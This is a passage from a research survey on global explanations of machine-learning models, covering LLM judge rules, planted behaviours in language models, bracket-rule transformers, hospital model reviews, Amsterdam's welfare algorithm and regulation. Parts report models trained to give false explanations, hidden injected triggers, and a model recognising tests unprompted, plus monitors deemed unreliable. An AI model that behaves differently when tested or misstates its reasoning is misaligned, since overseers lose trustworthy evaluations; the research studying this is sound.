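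Choosing the settings for a repair was also unreliable. With only two validation images for a rare combination, one image changes the accuracy for that combination by 50 percentage points and the average over all four combinations by 12.5. A setting can therefore look best by luck, especially when researchers try hundreds. For the follicles with SpRAy labels, choosing RR-ClArC's settings by validation accuracy was little better than choosing at random, and the selected model did worse than the uncorrected one (68.8% compared with 72.5%). With 25 validation images for each rare combination, one image would change the average by only one point, but researchers would have to know what the shortcut is before they could collect those images.

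## Predicting how language models will treat new inputs

Texts, like images, aren't tables of data, so researchers have to turn them into features before they can extract rules from a language model's outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can also look there for signs of how it will treat inputs unlike its training data. Both approaches have worked best in tests where the researchers already knew which rules to look for.

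### Rules for a model that judges texts

Companies increasingly use language models as judges, for example to flag harmful requests to a chatbot. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, summarise such a judge as a set of rules, using a method called GloVE. It starts from local explanations that give the arguments on both sides. In one example, a judge wrongly flags a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation is that the question looks harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The method has six steps:

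1. A separate language model lists concepts that support each possible verdict on a text.
2. LIME finds the words that most affected the judge's verdict.
3. A language model discards any concept that those words don't support.
4. The program links the concepts that supported a verdict to those that counted against it in the same text.
5. It groups similar concepts, and a language model suggests labels for each group. The program keeps the label that covers the most concepts, then repeats this step several times.
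6. It turns each remaining concept into a rule, such as "harmful if the text asks how to make a weapon, despite a video-game setting". A text matches if it contains the main concept and at least one of the concepts after "despite".

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from individual words. The table shows how often each method's rules gave the same verdict as two judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard:

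| Dataset | Granite, GloVE | Granite, GELPE | Llama, GloVE | Llama, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAI moderation | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that called everything harmful would agree with a good judge almost every time. XSTest is more informative because it mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. GloVE's rules matched the judges on 74% and 60% of the XSTest texts. GELPE's rules matched Llama Guard on 63%, but their F1 score was only 0.08, so they must have missed nearly all of the texts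 that Llama Guard called harmful.

The researchers also tested the rules on altered texts, which is closer to a change of setting. When they surrounded texts from the OpenAI dataset with unrelated material, the accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 29 percentage points, while that of GloVE's rules rose by 4. The rules are supposed to describe the judge, so this gap is a flaw in them, although Gajcin and colleagues count it as robustness. If the rules and the judge were about equally accurate before the change, as they were on the dataset as a whole, they must have disagreed on about a third of the altered texts. Someone who relied on the rules would not have foreseen the judge's failure. Surrogates for tabular models can lose fidelity in the same way when the data shift.

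Even when the rules match the judge's verdicts, people may not be able to use them to predict those verdicts. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues each read either the GloVE or the GELPE explanation and predicted the judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Recovering rules that researchers planted

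Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted known rules in language models, much as Liu and Yang planted flaws in clinical models. He gave GPT and Llama models hidden instructions to behave a certain way when a topic met some condition, such as oversimplifying it if it was controversial. He then tested whether rule-extraction methods could recover 14 such triggers from the models' explanations of topics like poverty and climate.

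To create columns, Sovrano asked each model to rate every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including how common, technical and controversial it is. He also measured the explanations themselves, for instance their length, readability and sentiment. His method, RuleSHAP, then looks for rules that connect the two:

1. Compute SHAP values for the 11 properties and give each property a weight that reflects their average size and spread.
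2. Grow boosted trees that choose properties with high weights more often. Each path through a tree is a candidate rule.
3. Fit a linear regression that keeps only a few rules, with a preference for those that use properties with high weights.

RuleFit, an established method, generates and selects rules in a similar way but without the SHAP weights. The planted rule came first in RuleSHAP's list 57% of the time, compared with 31% for RuleFit. Both methods recovered conditions on one property most easily and did worse on more complex triggers, which combined properties or applied to separate ranges of a score. Sovrano adds that many real behaviours are more complex than any of his triggers.

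RuleSHAP's rules can also describe only the properties recorded in its data columns. If a model gave worse explanations to people who wrote in poor English, no rule about the 11 topic properties could show it.

### Rules tied to neurons

Rules extracted from a model's outputs don't show which parts of the model produce the behaviour. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) link rules to individual neurons. They disable a neuron by holding its activity at an average value while the model generates its answer, and record which answers change. They then use RuleSHAP to search for a rule that predicts those changes. For example, answers might change when the first number in a sum is divisible by 3, or when the result lies between 175 and 200.

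Disabling every neuron separately would take too long, so the program disables large groups. It drops any group that has little effect, splits the others in half and repeats. This method found 97% of the neurons with the largest effects, using about 2% of the computation of an exhaustive search. The method can miss a neuron whose effect is visible only when the program disables it alone.

The researchers tested three models of up to 7 billion parameters on arithmetic with numbers below 300. They found 485 important neurons, and for 241 of them a rule predicted the changed answers on held-out problems with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Some of these successes may be luck. In the largest model, 114 neurons had rules that met this threshold on the held-out problems, but only 41 did when the researchers selected and scored the rules on all the problems.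 The researchers also linked some neurons to readable rules in a second task, which concerned safety behaviour.

As a check, Sovrano and colleagues repeated the search using rules fitted to shuffled outcomes. Across both tasks, the number of neurons with good held-out rules fell from 399 to 124, so rules fitted to the real outcomes help locate the neurons.

If a model does arithmetic with many narrow tricks, each for certain numbers, we have little reason to expect correct answers on problems where none of the tricks applies. That prediction about new inputs would be useful, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the held-out problems came from the same range as the others.

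### Bracket strings that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did test predictions about unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

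- Counting: o(n) = c(n)
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Counting | Nesting | Type used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `(()(` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, regularisation, random starting weights and order of training data. All of them correctly labelled at least 99% of held-out strings that resembled the training data. On strings like `())(`, where the rules disagree, 66 models always followed the counting rule and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Many of the others fell in between.

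Another 18 models judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on the familiar strings, where it would have given wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only for the kind of data they were trained on.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads at the end of each string, where the model produces its answer. A head passes on a weighted average of information about earlier symbols, so its weights show which symbols it draws on most. The researchers called a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to and including it, as at the third symbol of `())(`. They called a head "hierarchical" if its weights separated violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the familiar strings that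 contained both.

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 larger models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The method missed 32% of the models that followed this rule because they had no such head.

Li and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting the rule for models they had set aside. The table gives AUROCs:

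| Information used | Models set aside at random | Models with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics, such as the largest weight | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has already tested many similar models can therefore predict the rule best without using the model's internal activity. Internal activity becomes useful when the training settings are new, which is the more realistic case, but an AUROC of 0.73 is well short of reliable.

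The approach also worked, though less well, on 79 models that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that put more than 20% of their weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

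They found such a head in 59 of the models, and 76% of those 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. The paper's figures imply that about 67% of all the models did the same, so finding the head raises the probability of this behavior by only about nine percentage points.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A head that predicts the nesting rule may play no part in carrying it out. To find out, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models give equal weight to all earlier symbols, so that no head could single out particular brackets. This is a form of ablation, which means removing part of a model to see what it does. The result depended on the type of hierarchical head:

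- Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on violations. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the ablation, so the heads probably help to apply it.
- Sign-matching heads put more weight on violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets. Otherwise they put it on the other brackets. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more often after the ablation.

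The string `())(` suggests why sign-matching heads do harm. Only the third bracket shows that the nesting is wrong, but a sign-matching head puts its weight on the other three because the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every unfamiliar string in the test also has equal numbers, so the head draws on the symbols that make each one look acceptable.

It is less clear why models that learn the nesting rule develop these heads. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may work properly on familiar strings but malfunction on others. Regularisation makes the heads more common, which counts against their being left over from early training.

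The result is less striking because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. The harmful effect appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the predictions, ablation tends to reduce nesting for both types. So only some of the heads that predict the rule suppress it.

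On familiar strings, the ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. The size of this effect was also a poor predictor of the effect on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two was only 0.24, which means that one accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the other. Li and colleagues propose that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable elsewhere. Whatever the reason, a researcher who removes a component and sees no change on ordinary test data could be badly wrong to conclude that the component won't matter in a new setting.

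In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, so those heads seem neither to help nor to harm it.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use internal activity to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer a particular question correctly, rather than which rule a model follows. Their method also differs in relying on parts of the model that they know affect its answers.

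One task asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The correct solution is to compare the price with each amount and answer yes if it passes both comparisons. To find where the model stores the result of one comparison, the researchers run the model on two questions and copy part of its activity from one run to the other. If the answer changes as it should when only that result changes, that part probably stores the result.

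Counterfactual simulation copies the stored result from a new question into k questions that the model has already answered correctly. The score is the share of these in which the model gives the answer that the copied result implies:

score = (1/k) · Σᵢ [1 if the answer to question i matches the implied answer, otherwise 0]

Suppose an unfamiliar currency symbol keeps the model from properly completing the comparison. Copying the unclear result into 20 other questions might produce the implied answer in only 11, for a score of 0.55. A clear result might produce it in 19, for a score of 0.95. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the new question.

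Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the stored result from the model's activity, and uses the classifier's confidence in the most likely value as the score. This confidence tends to be low when the activity falls between two values or far from all of them.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks and changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect the answers. They compared the results with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its answer, and with a probe. The probe is a classifier that predicts correctness from the activity at the last word of the prompt, whether or not that activity affects the answer. The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten changes, using the best of four confidence scores:

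| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received an object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
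| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually worse. The advantage was largest for comparing prices and working out who received an object, tasks where researchers understand how the model finds the answer. It was small for exam questions, which cover subjects from algebra to law and share little except their format. On unaltered exam questions, the model's own confidence predicted slightly better.

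A signal that isn't tied to the mechanism can stop being predictive when the prompts change, as happened with the probe. On a task where the model had to identify who received an object, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar prompts to 0.44, slightly worse than chance, after the researchers reworded the prompts.

The method requires someone to have already worked out at least part of the mechanism. The researchers also chose changes that leave the correct answer the same, so the study doesn't cover concept shift. If a revised guideline changed the correct answer, the model could still carry out its old procedure perfectly, and counterfactual simulation would give the outdated answer a high score.

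### Does a useful clue have to be a cause?

The two studies support different sides of a dispute about what counts as a good interpretation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) presents the causal position. Claims that a group of neurons computes something, or that a feature controls an ability, are causal, so correlations alone can't establish them. For example, a classifier may accurately detect a concept in a model's activity, even though shifting the activity along the direction the classifier uses doesn't reliably change the model's behavior.

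Li and colleagues reply that prediction is a worthwhile goal in itself. Geneticists, for example, can link red hair to how well painkillers work without showing that one causes the other. Li and colleagues call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe hidden reality. They also argue that causal experiments are less decisive than they seem, because their findings often fail to carry over to new data.

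The experimental results don't conflict, because the studies address different questions. Li and colleagues compare many models. In their collection, training runs that produce the nesting rule also tend to produce hierarchical heads, so the presence of these heads helps predict whether a model has learned the rule, whatever the heads do. Huang and colleagues study a single model and check whether a known mechanism is operating when the model answers a particular question.

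A purely correlational clue can be a shortcut for the researcher, much as a blood-culture order can be for a sepsis model. Hierarchical heads predict the nesting rule only as long as training tends to produce the two together, and a new training method could break that link without warning. The fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings may be a mild case of this. We have better reason to expect the link to hold when the model needs the feature to produce its answer.

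But causal evidence does not guarantee correct predictions on new inputs. Causal effects in the bracket models changed greatly between familiar and unfamiliar strings, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* itself mentions circuits that explain a behaviour on test data but are brittle when the data shift. Some causes are also poor predictors. Huang and colleagues found early-layer activity that strongly affected the answer but only weakly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computes this activity easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The best evidence that either kind of clue is useful for prediction is therefore a record of correct predictions on new data.

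Causes matter much more to someone who wants to repair a model. A developer who saw that sign-matching heads are correlated with the nesting rule might strengthen those heads to increase nesting, but this would probably reduce it.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take a middle view. They argue that a theory of how models behave should be judged mainly by whether it makes correct predictions about unseen data, but that such predictions aren't enough for understanding, since one can fit a curve to past results without knowing what produces them. Naomi Saphra worked on both this paper and the bracket study, which suggests that the two positions are closer than they sound.

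### From small models to large ones

Several papers from 2026 propose testing interpretations by using them to make predictions about unfamiliar inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want researchers to study a model on familiar data, state where it will fail, and then build a test to check. For instance, if a translation model's internal representations of "doctor" and "male" are entangled, a researcher could predict mistakes about female doctors before seeing any. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. They fail attention patterns on all three, but the failing mark for prediction seems too harsh, given the bracket results.

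Large models are much harder to study in this way because nobody can train 270 of them to see which internal signs go with which behaviour. Li and colleagues add that individual attention heads tend to matter less in larger models, and that researchers seldom know the possible rules in advance except in artificial tasks.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal tools help predict the decisions of a somewhat larger model when the rule is hidden. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information. Each version followed its own decision tree, using one to four of the fields. Some versions also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, others learned to give false explanations, and the rest gave none. Another language model then saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output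 of one internal tool, and had to predict the rest.

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave a false explanation or none, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods estimate how much a small change in each field would affect the decision. Neither circuit tracing nor sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into learned features, reliably helped. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the unsuccessful tools mainly showed which fields and values were in the input, not which of them determined the decision.

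The limit of ten decisions makes the task harder than many real audits. Someone who could query such a model thousands of times could probably recover a small tree by ordinary surrogate extraction, without examining the model's internals. The new inputs also came from the same source as the ten examples, so the task does not test distribution shift.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict how models that solve olympiad mathematics will handle changed problems. Entrants get a problem that a model has solved, such as one about a triangle with given side lengths, and a type of change, such as different lengths. They have to predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The organisers check the predictions by generating many variants from a written solution. Half of the problems are new, so a model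 can't have memorised those from the internet.

The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, with equal numbers of robust and fragile solutions. A classifier based on the model's internal activity at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, and one based on signs of uncertainty while the model worked through the problem was right 69% of the time. The results varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the 58% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

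## Using global explanations in a review before deployment

A hospital that is considering a risk model from elsewhere can use a global explanation to decide what to test before relying on it. Such a review has five steps:

1. State which patients the model is for and which decision it will inform.
2. Obtain a summary of the whole model.
3. Ask people who know the hospital to mark relations that look implausible or that may hold only where the developers built the model.
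4. Turn each mark into a test on the hospital's own data.
5. Reject the model, repair it, restrict it to some patients or try it in a pilot.

The evidence mostly concerns single steps rather than the whole procedure. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the more detailed accounts of an inspection. Researchers at the University Hospital Münster in Germany trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM) to predict which patients would return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days of leaving intensive care. Two senior physicians and the developer then reviewed the model's curves.

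### Who the model is for

A model's description may leave out which patients its developers excluded. Hegselmann and colleagues excluded 3,975 stays, about a fifth of those still eligible, because the hospital had no three-day follow-up, including stays of patients who went home or to another facility. The researchers accept that this biased the selection, and a hospital that sends many patients straight home couldn't assume that the model works for them. The definition of the outcome also needs checking. The Münster data count a planned operation followed by a return to intensive care as a readmission, so a hospital that often operates in stages would have more of these false positives.

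The clinicians who will act on the score have to take part in this step, along with someone who knows how the hospital records its data. Münster's system had 6,496 kinds of entry, and the researchers relied on a senior physician to help reduce them to 169 usable variables. The buyer's staff should also try to fill every column the model needs, which they can do without outcome data. A missing column can matter a lot, as with the vancomycin code that was empty at five health systems.

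### Obtaining a summary

If the model is additive, the vendor can provide its effect curves. Otherwise, the hospital needs permission to run the model on its own patients' data so that its analysts can draw effect curves or extract a tree. Bohlen and colleagues point out that a hospital can examine an outside model in this way without seeing the vendor's training data. The analysts should build any surrogate themselves and measure its fidelity on local patients' data, because a highly faithful surrogate can still hide features that a reader would object to.

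The summary also has to be short enough to read. Hegselmann and colleagues' first model had 1,423 curves, so they set a limit of 80 curves for single features and 20 for pairs. The best version with single features had 80 curves and an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.652 for the full model. Its area under the precision-recall curve, their main measure, was 0.130, compared with 0.151. This measure is higher when fewer patients are flagged unnecessarily, and random guessing would score about 0.06, the share of patients with the outcome. Both differences are about as large as the variation between training periods, so they don't show whether limiting the number of curves helped or harmed the model.

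### What experts can and can't spot

The Münster team agreed on a list of possible problems before looking at any curves. They then discussed what each curve showed, checked it against the list and decided whether any problem was serious enough to remove the curve. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to invent an excuse for keeping a curve that improves accuracy. The final model used 67 features, which suggests the team removed about 13 of the 80 single-feature curves.

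After the inspection, the model had an AUROC of 0.680 and a precision-recall score of 0.119, close to the 0.665 and 0.123 of boosted trees. These scores don't show that the removed curves would have caused harm. To find out, the researchers would have had to run the model with and without those curves at another hospital. They retrained the models on records from Boston instead, so the results show that the method works there but not whether the Münster model transfers.

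Physicians can find curves that contradict medical knowledge. In the sepsis model for children that Wang and colleagues edited, predicted risk fell as breathing slowed and fluctuated as it quickened. The team raised the predicted risk for slow breathing and made the predicted risk for fast breathing rise steadily with the breathing rate.

It is less clear whether explanations make experts better judges of a model overall. Hegselmann and colleagues cite a review of 42 studies that applied explainable AI to health records. Only nine of the studies used readable models, and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results. Hegselmann and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which physicians understood EBMs and felt confident working with them, but this confidence does not show that the physicians could find a model's faults.

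Explanations can also create unwarranted trust, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanation of a bail model did among legal experts. Telling reviewers what to look for helps. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog classifiers, a warning helped people who saw concept scores reject the model that relied on a shortcut, but it also made them more doubtful about the model that didn't.

A mark therefore justifies running a test but not rejecting the model. Most marks may turn out to be harmless or noise, like most of the surprising relations that GPT-6 Astra listed in clinical models. Approval is also weak evidence, since a doctor in Dresden would probably have approved Boston's albumin curve. It therefore makes sense to test the few most important features even if nobody marks them.

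### Turning marks into tests

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about how a model works should be open to disproof. "The oxygen curve looks odd" isn't, but a prediction about what will happen to particular patients is. These are examples from cases described earlier:

| Mark | Test on local data | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| An important drug code may be specific to one hospital | Count the patients who have the code | No |
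| Antibiotic orders rank near the top | Recalculate the AUROC using only predictions made before the first order | Yes |
| Low inspired oxygen raises the predicted risk | Compare predicted and actual deaths among patients breathing ordinary air | Yes |
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk | Find out how many asthma patients go to intensive care, and whether the score could change that | No |

Suppose that 200 past patients breathed ordinary air and the model gave each a 12% risk of death, which predicts 24 deaths. If only eight died, the objection was justified, because the probability of eight or fewer deaths would be below 1 in 10,000 if the model were right. If 22 died, the hospital could drop the objection.

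Measuring the model's accuracy can't answer the asthma question, because the model may predict well until doctors start to act on its low scores. A clinician has to work out how those scores would change what doctors do.

A statistician should choose each test and its threshold before anyone looks at the outcomes. With 13 marks, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.004 for each. If the hospital has no recorded outcomes, it can run the model on current patients without showing anyone the scores, and wait for those patients' outcomes.

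### Choosing what to do

Rejecting the model is the obvious choice if a test fails on a feature the model relies on heavily and nobody can correct the fault. Some faults have simple fixes, such as converting a unit or recounting emergency visits, but others require changing the model, which a hospital usually can't do without the vendor. Wang and colleagues' program for editing curves lets users record the reason for each edit, which helps the next reviewer.

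If the model fails for one group, the hospital can withhold scores for those patients and use the model for the rest. A pilot makes sense once the model has passed the planned tests, because staff may respond to scores in ways that old records can't show. The people who decide whether to deploy the model need the authority to refuse it, and they should hear from those it would affect.

### Few documented decisions, and one in Amsterdam

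Published cases in which a global explanation changed a decision about deployment seem to be rare. The clearest is still the pneumonia project of the 1990s, which dropped its neural networks after another system's readable rules showed the asthma pattern. The reviews of the Münster and sepsis models led to changes in some curves, but they were research exercises.

Amsterdam's welfare department provides a well-documented decision about a readable model, although outcome tests were what decided it. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists analyse the city's code and results. The model was an EBM with 15 features that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city first ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts investigate the flagged ones again without consequences for the applicants. These figures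 compare Dutch citizens with others under the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

On the last measure, the model was harsher on Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Reading the 15 curves would not have revealed these figures, because none of the features recorded a characteristic protected by discrimination law. The designers knew that other features might be proxies for those characteristics, but they needed outcomes for each group to measure the effect.

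The city retrained the model with different weights for Western and non-Western applicants, and most of the gap between them disappeared. It then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In November 2023 the city shelved the project.

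Part of the failure came from a difference between the training data and the real population. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while the city's usual process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose that 7% was also the true share among applicants, and that the features were otherwise related to the label as before. Moving from a 50% share to a 7% share multiplies every applicant's odds by

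(0.07 / 0.93) / (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.075

The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. At that threshold, the odds would fall from 1.27 to 0.096, a probability of about 9%. In an EBM, this error affects only the baseline, so every curve could be correct even though the model flagged far too many people. The journalists note that a higher threshold could have fixed this part of the problem, but they have no simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

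Amsterdam had also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, as Lighthouse Reports describes elsewhere. They were judging whether the city should use such a system at all, which cannot be determined from curves or accuracy tests.

### Duties to explain and duties to test

Regulators generally ask for more testing than explanation. In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators want banks to assess whether a model's design is sound. They mention interpretability measures as one way to do this and comparison with other models as another, so a bank doesn't have to produce a global explanation.

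The regulators' expectations about testing are broader. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it as clients and markets change. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting its use. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe or unlawful practices.

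The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are knowledgeable, independent and influential enough to get a model changed. The Münster team had the knowledge and the influence, but one of its three members had developed the model. A hospital should have the vendor answer questions but have other people judge the answers.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone systems and medical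 devices among the regulated products.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, which is closer to a local explanation than a global one. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds they have set in advance, and Article 10 requires data that suit the place and setting of intended use. The Act does not require developers to supply the curves, so a hospital may have to draw them itself.

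In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. These nonbinding principles recommend data that represent the intended patients, tests under clinically relevant conditions and clear information for users.

### Inspecting language models before release

Developers of large language models inspect internal activity to find causes of unwanted behaviour and to check whether their tests are realistic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that the company Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns the model's activity at one word, h, into a written description. The second uses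 only that description to produce a reconstruction of the activity, ĥ. Training reduces

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. This training rewards descriptions that help the second part, whether or not they are true.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to use subtle signs of a foreign speaker to choose the language of its answer. In one case it still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so that word alone wasn't responsible.

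The tool also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results won't carry over to ordinary use. The tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But nobody can check such a description directly against what the model represents. A more direct approach is to suppress the internal signs of test awareness and rerun the tests, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

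These descriptions are local explanations, so auditors still have to choose which conversations to examine. They can also be false. For example, the tool might name a king who is never mentioned in a text about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words and check important findings by other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes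 them harder to monitor from their text alone. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
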